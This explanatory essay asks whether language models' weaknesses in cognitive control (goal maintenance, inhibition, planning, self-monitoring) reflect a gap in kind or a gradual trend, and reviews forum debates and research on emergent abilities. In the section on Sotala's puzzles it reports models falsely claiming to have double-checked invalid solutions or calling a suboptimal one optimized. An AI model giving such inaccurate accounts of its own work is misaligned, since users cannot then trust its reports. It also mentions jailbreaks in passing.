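# Cognitive control in language models: a qualitative gap or a quantitative trend?

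## What is cognitive control, and why is its improvement disputed?

Cognitive control, also called executive function, is the ability to direct thought and action toward a current goal despite habit, distraction or earlier errors. Psychologists developed the concept to describe people, particularly those with damage to the front of the brain, some of whom do well on intelligence tests but cannot manage their everyday lives. Writers on artificial intelligence now also apply it to several things that language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, do badly or used to do badly: staying on task, planning, ignoring irrelevant material and catching their own mistakes. Models have become better at these things, but there is dispute over what sort of improvement this is and whether models still differ from people in kind.

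Miller and Cohen (2001), in *An Integrative Theory of Prefrontal Cortex Function*, illustrate cognitive control with the example of crossing a street. In most of the world, pedestrians should look left before stepping off the kerb, and after years of practice they do so automatically. In England, traffic comes from the right. A visitor who keeps in mind that she is in England looks right, and may cross several streets safely. If she forgets, she looks left again, because the old habit is as strong as ever. If she stays long enough, looking right also becomes a habit, and she no longer has to remind herself where she is.

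So the same turn of the head requires cognitive control in her first week and none after a year. Someone who watches her cross one street cannot tell whether she is using control or acting out of habit. The same difficulty comes up constantly with language models, because developers can turn almost any task into a habit by training a model on enough examples of it.

Miller and Cohen also propose a mechanism. Pathways in the brain compete, and by default the most practised one wins. The prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead, maintains a pattern of activity that represents the goal. This pattern sends signals that strengthen whichever pathway fits the goal, allowing it to beat a more practised one. The system must hold the goal steady against distraction until the task is done, but drop it when circumstances change, and these demands conflict. It must meet both without an inner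 controller that makes the decisions, because that controller would itself need explaining.

### The parts of cognitive control

*Goal maintenance* means keeping the current goal in mind, which the visitor fails to do when she forgets which country she is in. *Inhibition* means holding back a habitual response that the current goal does not call for. In the Stroop task, the classic test of inhibition, a person sees the word GREEN in red ink and has to name the colour of the ink. Reading is so automatic that "green" comes to mind first. The task also requires *conflict resolution*, which means selecting a weaker but relevant response over a stronger, irrelevant one. Inhibition and conflict resolution overlap heavily, but conflict can also arise without a habit, as when an ambiguous situation suggests two reasonable actions. Patients with frontal damage find the Stroop task hard, especially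 when the instructions keep changing.

*Flexible switching* is the ability to drop one rule and take up another. Psychologists often test it with the Wisconsin card sort, where people sort cards by shape, colour or number and the correct rule changes periodically. Miller and Cohen report that patients with prefrontal damage learn the first rule with little trouble but cannot adapt when it changes. *Planning* means working out a sequence of steps before taking them, as in the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one.

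*Self-monitoring*, which belongs alongside these, means tracking one's own errors and confidence while working, and acting on what one finds. Many psychologists class it as metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, also lists metacognition separately from executive functions. The distinction is sensible, but in practice each depends on the other. For example, a person who notices a mistake and carries on regardless has monitored their work but not used control to correct it.

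In *The Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions*, Miyake, Friedman and colleagues (2000) tested 137 college students to investigate whether cognitive control is one ability or several. Earlier researchers had found that scores on different tests of control were only weakly correlated, usually at 0.40 or less, and many had inferred that the tests measure separate abilities. Miyake and colleagues thought this inference was premature because of what they call the task impurity problem. Control always operates on some other process, such as reading or vision, so a poor score on a test may reflect poor reading or poor vision. To get around this, they chose several simple tasks for each of three functions (shifting between tasks, updating the contents of working memory, and inhibition) and used statistics to extract what the tasks for each function had in common.

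The three functions were moderately correlated but clearly separable. Among the traditional tests, card sorting depended mostly on shifting. The Tower of Hanoi looks like a test of planning but depended mostly on inhibition, presumably because the tempting move is often wrong. Performance on two tasks at once was not related to any of the three functions. The researchers did not measure planning itself because they regarded it as a higher-level ability that is harder to define precisely.

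The general picture has lasted, and *Unity and Diversity of Executive Functions* (Friedman and Miyake, 2016) still describes functions that are shared but distinct. How to divide them is less certain. *The unity and diversity of executive functions* (Karr, Areshenkoff and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the later statistical studies and found that they support inconsistent models, some with a single factor and others with a more complicated structure. Claims that "cognitive control" has improved in language models therefore need care, because inhibition might improve while planning does not, and a better score on a planning puzzle might come from something other than planning.

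### What a language model does

A language model is a program that estimates how likely a piece of text is. LessWrong's *Language Models (LLMs)*, a reference page on an online forum, gives the example that "Hello, how are you?" is likely and "Hello, fnarg horses" is not. The program can use these estimates to write, by repeatedly choosing a likely next *token* (a word or piece of a word) given the tokens before it.

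The *context window* is the longest stretch of text that a model can take into account at once. It must hold the user's instructions, any documents, the conversation so far and the model's own output. Text outside the window has no effect unless a person or program puts it back. The goal of a task is usually a line or two in the window, surrounded by much more text that may steer the model away from it.

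A language model's habits come from training. Developers adjust the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until it predicts a vast body of human writing well. In ordinary use, the weights then stay fixed. This training gives the model a strong tendency to continue familiar text in the familiar way. If a user types in a famous riddle with one detail changed so that the usual answer is wrong, that answer competes with the correct one, much as the word GREEN competes with the red ink it is printed in.

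Developers then train models further by *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A *chain of thought* is text in which a model works through intermediate steps before it answers. These steps go into the context window, so the model can build on them as it writes, restate the goal, or test an idea and abandon it. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before it answers. An *agent* is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many actions towards a goal. For example, it might run a piece of code, read the error message, edit the code and run it again. This can go on for hours, and the model can lose track of what it is doing at each repetition.

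### The exchange on LessWrong

In 2025, a post on the same forum called *What LLMs lack* listed eight weaknesses of the large language models (LLMs) of the day. The first was planning, with tic-tac-toe, chess and block-stacking puzzles as examples of tasks that models still got strangely wrong. The others were coping with unfamiliar situations, combining knowledge from different areas, learning in the middle of a problem, memory, telling fact from fantasy, agency and cognitive control. The entry on agency describes very smart models that are poor at getting things done, rather like the frontal patients.

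Cognitive control is only the eighth item in the post, where it is defined narrowly as the ability to ignore irrelevant information completely and to treat a principle as absolute. According to the post, models lack this ability, which explains their failures on trick questions, their vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) and much of their general unreliability.

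According to the post, the eight abilities, though varied, are all ones that people can exercise only consciously. People can do some other demanding things without being conscious of them, such as driving a familiar route and arriving with no memory of the drive. The post then appeals to theories on which consciousness combines separate pieces of information into a coherent whole, and gives two reasons why present models are bad at this. First, the space in which they combine information is small. A few thousand numbers, perhaps a few tens of thousands, feed into the choice of the next token, compared with probably hundreds of millions of neurons in the relevant parts of the brain. Second, the information is divided into tokens, which share a common form across English and French but not across, say, chess moves and talk about chess. The post concludes that a "qualitative algorithmic gap"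 separates language models from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the range and competence of a person.

The argument has three weaknesses. First, it compares the size of whole networks of neurons with the numbers at a single token, but according to the post's own discussion of memory, a model's state is spread over all the tokens in its context, which makes the space far larger. Second, the driving example assumes that memories form only through conscious experience. This is close to what the argument needs to show, since memory is one of the eight abilities. Third, the evidence is a list of failures from 2025, which cannot show whether the failures were shrinking. Even by the post's account, planning went wrong mainly in areas where developers had not done much reinforcement learning.

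A commenter on the post made a related point about self-monitoring, that a model will sometimes explain correctly why its approach is not working and then do the same thing again. The commenter suspected that this is part of why agents get stuck, since identifying a mistake is not enough if they do not act on it.

Another commenter rejected the appeal to consciousness, arguing that short-term memory and learning do not really require conscious attention, and that conscious attention is mostly different from consciousness in the sense of felt experience. The commenter proposed cognitive control as a better theme for many of the items, since it could cover planning, agency, the prevention of hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and maybe the combining of knowledge. This makes the eighth item a heading for half the list and brings the term much closer to how psychologists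 use it. The commenter added, "It's been improving though, so it doesn't necessarily indicate a qualitative gap."

The commenter claimed only that weak cognitive control need not be a sign of a gap, without denying that there is one. Whether improvement supports even this modest claim depends on what counts as a difference in kind.

### Two questions in one

The post compares models with people, while the reply compares newer models with older ones and uses that to draw a conclusion about models and people. The two comparisons are easy to confuse because "qualitative gap" can describe either.

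A *gap to humans* is a claimed difference in kind between how models and people exercise control, and a *break between generations* is a claimed difference in kind between newer models and their predecessors. Without such a break, the improvement is a *quantitative trend*, meaning progress along one continuous scale with no new mechanism and no departure from the earlier curve.

Either claim can be true without the other. If each new model had simply absorbed more habits than the last, it would fail in fewer situations and its scores would climb smoothly. It might still lack whatever lets the visitor to England override a habit on her first day there, so there would be a gap but no break. If training in long chains of thought gave reasoning models a new way of holding a goal, and it worked much as it does in people, there would have been a break that closed the gap. If the new ability were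 quite unlike the human one, there would be both a break and a gap. If control differed only in degree from the earliest chatbots to people, there would be neither.

People who agree that today's models fall short of humans disagree about how much this implies. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, another forum post, treats certain failures as strong evidence that AGI needs new breakthroughs, but says later success on the same tasks would be no evidence of the ability to reach AGI, because developers will patch the published examples. That concern is fair for those examples, but someone who believes in the gap then needs to explain which successes would count. Seth Herd, an alignment researcher who approaches language models through cognitive neuroscience, says that current models have "very little executive function" for planning and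 self-control, and thinks that adding it, along with memory for past experiences, could produce real AGI. *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop* similarly describes a "metacognitive gap" in self-monitoring that will probably narrow or close soon. On both views, the gap is a missing part that engineers already have some idea how to add.

### Why forecasters care

*What LLMs lack* begins by suggesting that understanding the limitations of models may be the most important step towards accurately estimating when AGI will arrive, because a forecaster can extrapolate a trend. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the longest task an agent can usually finish takes a skilled person one hour, and that this length doubles every six months. A working month is about 160 hours, or 7.3 doublings from one hour, so agents should reach month-long tasks in a little under four years. This forecast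 may be wrong, but it gives a date and can be checked against each new model.

If nobody yet has the idea that would close a gap, forecasters cannot use a rising curve for some other ability to predict when AGI will arrive. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six problems it considers unsolved, including hierarchical planning (breaking a large goal into smaller ones) and reliability, and claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. On that view, AGI has to wait for the solutions, which could come next year or in thirty years because progress in basic science is hard to predict. If Herd is right that the missing parts are mostly a matter of engineering, the wait could be short, but forecasters would still have to estimate its length from a judgement about research rather than from the curve.

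After a break between generations, the forecaster still has a curve, but its older points follow a different trend from the newer ones. If the doubling time was twelve months before the break and six months after it, fitting a single line to all the points gives a doubling time in between, so the forecast date for month-long tasks is too late. Dropping the older points removes that error but leaves only a few recent models to extrapolate from.

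## What would count as a change in kind?

People use "qualitative" in at least four senses when they argue about the gap between language models and humans or the break between generations of models. These senses lead to different predictions, so evidence that settles the question in one sense may not settle it in another.

A change in kind may mean *a jump*, where newer models perform far better than a forecaster would have expected from a curve fitted to the older ones. (Some apparent jumps come only from how researchers score a test.) It may also mean *a new mechanism*, a different internal process for reaching the answer. In that case, researchers should find the process inside the model and see its effects in the model's mistakes. A model that overrides habits by holding on to a goal should slip when it loses the goal, like the visitor who forgets that she is in England, whereas one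 that has only learned many habits should slip when it meets a situation that none of them fits.

*New reach* means that skill carries over to unfamiliar tasks, so that models score almost as well on tasks unlike anything in training as on familiar ones. *A limit* is a shortfall that more training of the same sort does not remove. If there is a limit, errors will stop falling, however much data and computing power developers add, until somebody changes the method.

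A program that multiplies numbers can show how one of the four can occur without the others. Suppose it looks up every answer in a table, and its makers add a thousand entries a month. There are 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers, so its score on two-digit problems climbs steadily and reaches 100% in the ninth month. The mechanism never changes, and the program still scores zero on three-digit problems. If the makers had added all the entries at once, the score would have jumped without a new mechanism or any ability to solve three-digit problems.

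Now the makers replace the table with long multiplication, which the program uses to get 97% of two-digit problems right. The performance curve shows a small drop, even though the mechanism is new and the program can now multiply three-digit numbers, for which a table would need 810,000 entries. If the program has room for only eight digits of working, no amount of practice will get it through a ten-digit problem. Most people who understand long multiplication perfectly well have a similar limit when they try it in their heads.

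### Does improvement count against a gap?

The LessWrong commenter's point that cognitive control has been improving is a good reply to the claim that language models cannot get better at it, but a much weaker reply to the claim that they lack a mechanism, since the table-based program improved every month without acquiring one. Steady improvement does not rule out a limit either. If each new model halved the remaining distance to 80% on some test, the scores could run 60%, 70%, 75%, 77.5%, and every model would beat the one before without any reaching 80%.

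So improvement removes one reason to believe in a gap, which is that a weakness must be built in if no generation of models has reduced it. To conclude that there is no gap, we would also need to know how the improvement came about or where it is heading.

Thane Ruthenis, a LessWrong writer who doubts that language models will lead to AGI, takes this point furthest. Zvi (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, argued that one underwhelming release from OpenAI was no reason to dismiss the prospect of AGI within years. In a comment on the post, Ruthenis called rapid progress "indisputable" but denied that it was progress towards AGI. Ruthenis imagines an infinitely large flowchart that pairs every possible sequence of observations with the action an intelligent being would take, and argues that if a computer could run it, the flowchart would behave intelligently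 without having the structure of an intelligence. Any finite flowchart would only approximate the behaviour, and the approximation would quickly get worse as the flowchart shrank.

Ruthenis's real-world example is Cyc, a project to build general intelligence by entering knowledge by hand. Its staff entered about 30 million statements over some 2,000 person-years, and the total roughly doubled every six years, which would have looked excellent on a chart. Ruthenis regards the deep learning industry as the same project on a larger scale, with companies paying experts to write out examples of their reasoning for models to imitate.

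Another commenter, niplav, asked why anyone should define AGI by its internals when what matters is its capabilities. Ruthenis answered that there is a difference between a function and its Taylor polynomial. A Taylor polynomial is a sum of simple terms that imitates a more complicated function near a chosen point. For the sine function near zero, the first three terms are

x − x³/6 + x⁵/120.

This gives 0.8417 at x = 1, where the true value is 0.8415, but about 677 at x = 10, where the true value is −0.54. It takes thirteen terms to get within 0.1 of the true value at x = 10, and those thirteen are far off by x = 100. Enough terms will make the error as small as one likes over any fixed range, but every one of these polynomials eventually grows without bound, while the sine stays between −1 and 1.

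If language models approximate human thought as the polynomial approximates the sine, their scores on any given test can become nearly perfect while they still fail badly on some problems outside it. Ruthenis expects such approximations to be erratic, brilliant at some problems and worse than a toddler at others, and to need far more computing power than the real thing. They might also be unable to extend themselves to longer tasks without help. Some forecasters expect the time horizon (the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model can usually complete) to grow at an ever faster rate as models acquire general skills of agency. Ruthenis agrees that this is likely if models really are acquiring those skills, but thinks a mere approximation might stay on the present trend indefinitely. On this view, a steady trend is compatible with a gap and may even be a symptom of one.

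The analogy shows that improvement and a gap can coexist, but not that they do in language models. It also assumes that there is a sine function to approximate. Ruthenis believes that there is a "correct" algorithm for general intelligence and that people use it. niplav suspected that there are many ways of thinking with different strengths, and no single thing called thinking. If so, people may also use a patchwork of methods, and both people and language models would be polynomials in the analogy.

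A further reply in the same discussion is more damaging to the analogy, because it concerns whether an approximation can correct its own errors. Human decisions are noisy, but people can reach almost any degree of certainty in mathematics by checking their work. A three-term polynomial has no mechanism for detecting that an input is out of range and adding a fourth term. A system with good self-monitoring could do something like that, so whether models can find and fix their own mistakes matters more to this dispute than whether they score a few points higher on a familiar test.

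### Can small steps lead to a new mechanism?

Even if today's models lack some mechanism that people have, developers might develop it by improving the models gradually. Ruthenis (2025) doubts this as well, and predicted in *A Bear Case* that no known line of progress would lead to AGI and that somebody would have to find a different approach. A commenter objected that evolution produced human intelligence through a long series of small changes, so small changes to language models might do the same.

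Ruthenis replied that evolution can move from one organism to any other through small changes to DNA, provided that everything in between is good enough to survive, but that inventors have no such path. Nobody arrived at the aeroplane by gradually improving carriages, or at the nuclear bomb by tinkering with TNT. Ruthenis also argued that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was not a gradual adjustment of the simpler networks before it.

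Thomas Kwa, another participant, thought that this exaggerated the size of the steps. In a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, entrants had used 21 separate innovations to cut the training time by a factor of 15. The transformer itself drew on several earlier inventions, and when Kwa looked at how well models predicted text over the years, he found basically no discontinuity when it arrived, only a possible change of slope. Ruthenis answered that the best technology for a job often comes from a different lineage than the one it replaces. Cars, for example, replaced horses but were not developed from them. Kwa agreed, and added that the cars of 1910 were only a little better than horses.

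By the end, the two more or less agreed that a new lineage can take over without any jump in performance. Ruthenis suggested this happens because new approaches usually start out worse than the established one, and people adopt them as soon as they are slightly better. A smooth curve in performance is therefore poor evidence against a new mechanism. Ruthenis also withdrew most of the claim that no continuous path connects one technology to another.

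The argument about discrete steps applies only to how engineers invent designs. By Ruthenis's own account, training a given design is a continuous search like evolution, which adjusts the weights a little at a time and can in principle get from any program the network can run to any other. So if a transformer can run something like human cognitive control, the argument doesn't rule out ordinary training finding it gradually. To learn whether training does find it, one has to look at how models behave on problems that training did not cover.

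### Sotala's argument from surprising failures

Kaj Sotala did this in April 2025 in *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*. One problem was a sliding puzzle with six pieces on a three-by-three board, in which the model had to find the shortest sequence of moves from one arrangement to another. Claude 3.7, a reasoning model from Anthropic, wrote that it had double-checked its solution several times, then gave one in which pieces vanished and reappeared. GPT-4.5 solved the puzzle in 30 moves and called its solution "carefully reasoned and optimized", although the shortest solution takes 15 moves.

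Yet when Sotala first asked Claude how to solve such puzzles in general, it named a suitable algorithm. Given the same puzzle in the next message, it wrote a program and found the 15-move solution. Claude already had the knowledge but did not use it until a question brought it up, which looks like a failure of control.

Other failures were more everyday. Models that Sotala had told to ask exactly one question at a time kept asking several. In a story about federal agents investigating a haunted hospital, Claude had them pose as health inspectors, although they could have used their own legal authority. Sotala compares this to people deciding to pass the time with video games during a power cut, because they follow an established pattern before asking whether it makes sense.

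The argument is that these tasks are easy, many of them easy enough for a child at elementary school, and that a little training on any of them would fix the models' failures. But the models had already had a vast amount of training on similar things, and that training did not carry over. An AGI would by definition have to cope with novelty. The conclusion is that a system whose training fails to carry over even this far probably needs some breakthrough to become one.

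In terms of the four senses, Sotala observes poor reach, explains it by a missing mechanism, and infers a limit. The observation is solid for the models of early 2025, but the inference is weaker, because poor reach in one generation of models does not show how reach will change in the next. Sotala recognises this and says that scaling might be enough after all if generalisation again improved with model size at the old rate.

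The post's claim that later success on these same tasks would be "zero evidence" of an ability to reach AGI rests on the sound point that a test result is evidence only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than the other. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model without the gap solves a fresh puzzle 80% of the time and a model with the gap solves it 20%. Success on a fresh puzzle then favours "no gap" by four to one. But if both kinds of model have trained on the puzzle and always solve it, success isn't evidence for either hypothesis.

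"Zero" is still too strong, since nobody outside the company knows whether it trained on a particular puzzle. If the chance that it did is one half, the model without the gap succeeds 90% of the time and the model with it 60%, so success favours "no gap" by three to two, which is weak evidence. Commenters also reported that o1, an OpenAI model older than the post, had solved the sliding puzzle by writing a search program, and that o4-mini, released within days of the post, gave the right answer too, so neither can have learned the puzzle from Sotala. These successes do not show that the gap is closed, but they deserve some weight.

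If surprising failures on new tasks support the claim, success on new tasks has to count against it. Sotala accepts something like this, and predicted in the discussion that models would keep showing puzzling deficiencies in important tasks they hadn't been trained to do. But anyone who searches long enough will find a puzzling deficiency in almost any system, including people. To make the prediction testable, someone has to decide in advance how to choose the new tasks and how low a failure rate would refute it.

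The tasks also need a human comparison. One commenter tried the sliding puzzle using only text, with no copying and pasting. The commenter moved a piece into an occupied square, mixed up the current position with the target, and drew the board wrongly. Each time, they noticed the mistake, backed up and carried on, and they reached a correct 15-move solution. In this one case, at least, a person working under similar restrictions made many of the same mistakes as the models but differed in correcting them.

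### Incapable, or just unreliable?

A commenter who had spent about nine months on the question thought Sotala's view was plausible but very hard to confirm, because a model that fundamentally can't generalise looks much like an unreliable one that will keep improving. The commenter had collected the strongest concrete challenges to the generality of language models, and four months later performance on them had improved dramatically. Performance had also improved on many other tasks that people had predicted models could not do.

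Sotala replied that the record can be read the opposite way. With every release, somebody has announced that models now really reason, and users have gone on finding the same sort of failure. Both readings are fair. Predictions about particular tasks have often been wrong, while the general prediction of further odd failures has held up well, partly because it is much harder to refute.

A numerical example shows why the two possibilities are so hard to tell apart. Suppose one family of models can't get below a 10% error rate, and each generation halves the gap between its error rate and that floor. Suppose another family has no floor, and each generation makes 40% fewer errors than the last.

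| Generation | Error rate with a 10% floor | Error rate with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 25% | 24% |
| 3 | 17.5% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 13.8% | 8.6% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 5.2% |
| 6 | 10.9% | 3.1% |

On a test of 100 tasks, chance alone moves an error rate of around 15% by three or four points either way, so nobody could tell from the first three generations which family they were looking at. The difference is fairly clear by the sixth generation if the test is still fresh and developers have not changed their training methods, though neither condition is easy to meet.

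Reasoning models are such a change of method. Sotala at first gave about a 70% chance that they would make no difference to the overall picture, reasoning that a longer chain of thought doesn't help a model that is heading the wrong way. During the discussion, Sotala started a sentence with "let me consider this from an opposite angle", then realised that this was a general-purpose way of thinking that developers could teach to a model. A model could also learn to reread its instructions, or to check whether anything it had written contradicted what came before. Sotala lowered the estimate to "something like 30% at most".

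### Control as a set of learned habits

If general habits of checking are enough to fix these failures, human control may also consist largely of such habits. Seth Herd, who had told Sotala that no breakthroughs were needed, takes roughly this view. *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities*, a post from February 2026, gives the fullest version. Herd appears to have written it, since its author claims some of his earlier essays as their own.

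The post describes skills for managing one's own thinking, such as pausing partway through a complicated question to ask what to think about next, or recalling one's provisional conclusions before changing the subject. Much of the skill is remembering to do these things at the right moment. People do them deliberately at first, but with practice they become fast and automatic, and people stop noticing them, much as an expert skier can no longer list the separate skills in a turn.

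Control can itself be a habit, even though its purpose is to override habits, because a habit can consist of stopping to check. A seasoned traveller might automatically ask herself at every kerb which country she is in, and use the answer to decide which way to look for traffic.

Herd also offers an explanation for why models lag behind. Almost any text shows grammar, less of it shows reasoning, and hardly any shows how people manage their reasoning, because they seldom write that down. A model that learns from text will therefore learn to manage its reasoning last. People can also invent a way of working, try it out and practise it until it becomes a habit, whereas a model's weights normally stay fixed after training. Herd is optimistic about closing the gap because developers have several promising ways to train such skills and a commercial reason to do so.

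On this account, language models do fall short in reach today, but this is not a permanent limit, and their mechanism differs from people's much less than Ruthenis supposes. Herd adds that people are not very good at carrying skills over either. When psychologists teach students a puzzle and then change its names and appearance, the students often do not apply what they learned.

The learned-habits view is weakest on how far the habits extend. A habit of checking helps only if something triggers it, and a truly unfamiliar situation may contain none of the usual cues. Herd does not claim that habits explain everything, and also describes brain circuits that detect conflict and halt an action before it starts. Herd concedes that nobody knows how many of these skills people have, how they learn them or how much they matter. If training models to check their work on mathematics also made them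 better at keeping a story consistent, that would favour the learned-habits view. If every field needed its own training, Ruthenis's flowchart would seem the better description.

| Sense of "qualitative" | Observation that would support it | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A jump | New models score far above the curve that fitted the older ones, whichever reasonable way researchers score the test | New models fall on the old curve |
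| A new mechanism | Researchers find an internal process that the older models lack, and the ability disappears when they disable it | The same process explains old and new performance, and has only become stronger |
| New reach | Scores hold up on fresh, unfamiliar tasks where older models' scores collapsed | Scores drop as sharply as before when the tasks are unfamiliar |
| A limit | Errors on fresh tasks level off despite more training of the same sort, and fall again only after a change of method | Errors on fresh tasks keep falling to the human rate with more training of the same sort |

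## Can smooth progress look like a jump?

Whether a curve of test scores shows a jump depends heavily on what the test counts as success. Suppose an agent has to make a complicated travel booking that takes 100 steps, and one wrong step ruins it. An agent that gets 90% of its steps right will almost never succeed, while one that gets 99.9% right usually will. The success rate can therefore appear to jump even though the agent's accuracy on each step may have improved steadily.

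Suppose that each of L steps succeeds with probability p, whatever happened at the other steps, and that the agent cannot repair an error. The whole task then succeeds with probability p^L. To find the length that the agent completes half the time, set p^L = 0.5 and take logarithms, which gives

L = ln 0.5 / ln p.

If p is 0.99, the length is about 69 steps. It is about 138 steps at 0.995 and 693 at 0.999. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of less than one percentage point, makes the length ten times greater because it cuts the error rate from 1% to 0.1%. When errors are rare, the length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length.

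The table shows an imaginary family of models in which each generation makes half as many errors per step as the last.

| Generation | Per-step accuracy | Success on 100-step tasks | Length completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | under 0.001% | 4 steps |
| 2 | 92% | 0.02% | 8 steps |
| 3 | 96% | 1.7% | 17 steps |
| 4 | 98% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 5 | 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 6 | 99.5% | 61% | 138 steps |

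The three measures give different impressions of the same models. Per-step accuracy alone makes progress seem to be running out. The success rate on 100-step tasks suggests that an ability appeared around the fourth generation, while the last column shows steady doubling.

Real agents break both assumptions, because their errors are not independent and can sometimes be repaired. Suppose an agent gets 1% of its steps wrong but notices and fixes nine in ten of those errors before they do any harm. Its effective error rate is 0.1%, so the longest task it can complete half the time grows from 69 steps to 693. An agent that made a tenth as many errors and fixed none would do equally well. Gaining the ability to self-monitor could therefore produce the same curve as an ordinary gain in accuracy, even though only self-monitoring involves a new mechanism.

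### The debate over emergent abilities

Researchers have debated this since 2022, mostly using results on arithmetic and exam questions. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so that it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On one set of arithmetic problems, versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion weights. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

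Some of the examples bear on cognitive control. Prompting models to write out a chain of thought improved their answers to maths problems only in models with about 100 billion weights or more. In an example involving self-monitoring, asking a model how likely its own answer was to be right worked better than the standard way of measuring its confidence, but only in the largest model tested, which had 52 billion weights.

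Wei and colleagues suspected that scoring was partly responsible for the jumps. For six of the tasks, they also measured the *loss*, which falls as a model assigns a higher probability to the correct answer. The loss improved even among small models whose scores stayed near chance. But they doubted that scoring explained everything, because jumps also appeared on classification tasks, where small errors can't add up over a long answer.

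Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo developed the suspicion into a general argument in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). They model the effect as p^L, treating each token of an answer as a step. They had GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, then scored the same answers in two ways. Performance on the longer answers jumped with model size when only a perfect answer counted, but improved smoothly when they counted how many tokens were wrong. They also generated more test questions and found that small models that had seemed to score zero did slightly better than chance. The second generation in the table above would complete about one 100-step task in 4,000, so a test with a few hundred tasks would probably record no successes.

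Multiple-choice scoring can create a jump even without a chain of steps. A model earns the mark only if it gives the right option the highest probability. That probability can rise from 10% to 30% without changing the score if another option stays ahead, and then a rise of a few more points can earn the mark. LaMDA had shown jumps of this sort on some tasks, but they disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored it with the Brier score, which measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, appeared under just two measures, multiple-choice scoring and exact match.

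The same reasoning makes a well-known example look less sudden. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, presents three-digit addition as a striking case of sudden improvement. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. If the answers have three digits and errors on each digit are independent, taking cube roots gives per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The first step roughly doubles the model's size and the second multiplies it by more than 13, so per-digit accuracy rose faster per doubling in the first step than in the second.

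Berti and colleagues doubt that partial credit is the right measure. If a model adds 4237 and 5487 and gives 2724 instead of 9724, only one digit is wrong, but the answer is out by 7,000. They also point out that the plots showing smooth accuracy use a logarithmic scale, on which a rise from 10% to 100% looks no bigger than one from 1% to 10%. A smooth partial-credit curve doesn't show that the model adds by the same method throughout, since it could get most digits right before learning to carry. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported jumps were artefacts, and said that models might still have emergent abilities.

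### Jumps that survive a better measure

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The models had between 300 million and 32 billion weights. The researchers plotted test scores against each model's average loss in predicting its training text, rather than against its size. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size.

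On eight of the twelve tests, scores improved from the beginning as loss fell. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of maths word problems, models did no better than chance until the loss reached about 2.2. Du and colleagues also scored the exam questions with two continuous measures, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score, and the threshold remained. The Brier score did improve before the threshold, but only towards 0.75, the score a model gets by giving each of four options a probability of 25%. So the early gains came from models becoming less confident in wrong answers, without getting better at identifying the right ones.

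This is good evidence that scoring doesn't explain every threshold, but it covers only the exam questions. The researchers scored the maths problems only on whether the final answer was right, so p^L could explain the threshold there. The change was also more a bend than a leap, since scores climbed gradually once the loss had fallen below 2.2.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, tested whether luck could produce a jump. A number called the seed determines a model's random starting weights and the random order of its training examples. Researchers usually train one model of each size, but Zhao and colleagues trained 200 small networks of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not.

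To see how this creates a jump, suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed ones 5%, and that the chance of success at three increasing sizes is 30%, 45% and 60%. The average score rises steadily, from about 31% to 43% to 56%. But the most likely result of a single run is 5% at the first two sizes and 90% at the third. In the experiment, too, the most common score jumped at a certain size while the average rose more smoothly. The runs still formed two clusters when the researchers replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst token in each answer.

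The clusters themselves appeared suddenly. Single-layer networks never learned the longer sums, however wide they were, and successful runs first appeared at a definite minimum size. Zhao and colleagues take this minimum to be the true threshold for learning the skill. It was smaller than the size at which most runs succeeded, so a curve with one run per size would place the threshold too high.

The researchers could not afford to train large language models hundreds of times, so they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with half a billion weights, randomised its last layers, and trained it further on a mixture of news and exam questions, using 80 different seeds. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, the scores formed two clusters, and above 20%, every run scored around chance or better. The runs in the low cluster had failed to learn the multiple-choice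 format, so the experiment mainly shows a sudden change in whether a model gives a valid answer and is weaker evidence about reasoning.

A third experiment comes closer to showing a change in kind. The researchers trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a cruder rule based on word order. They then used new sentences to test which rule each network had learned. Networks with three layers scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. Among six-layer networks with the same training, most scored 100% because they had learned the grammatical rule, and some scored zero because they had learned the word-order rule.

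If large models behave like this, an apparent break between generations may partly reflect a lucky training run. Nobody has shown that they do.

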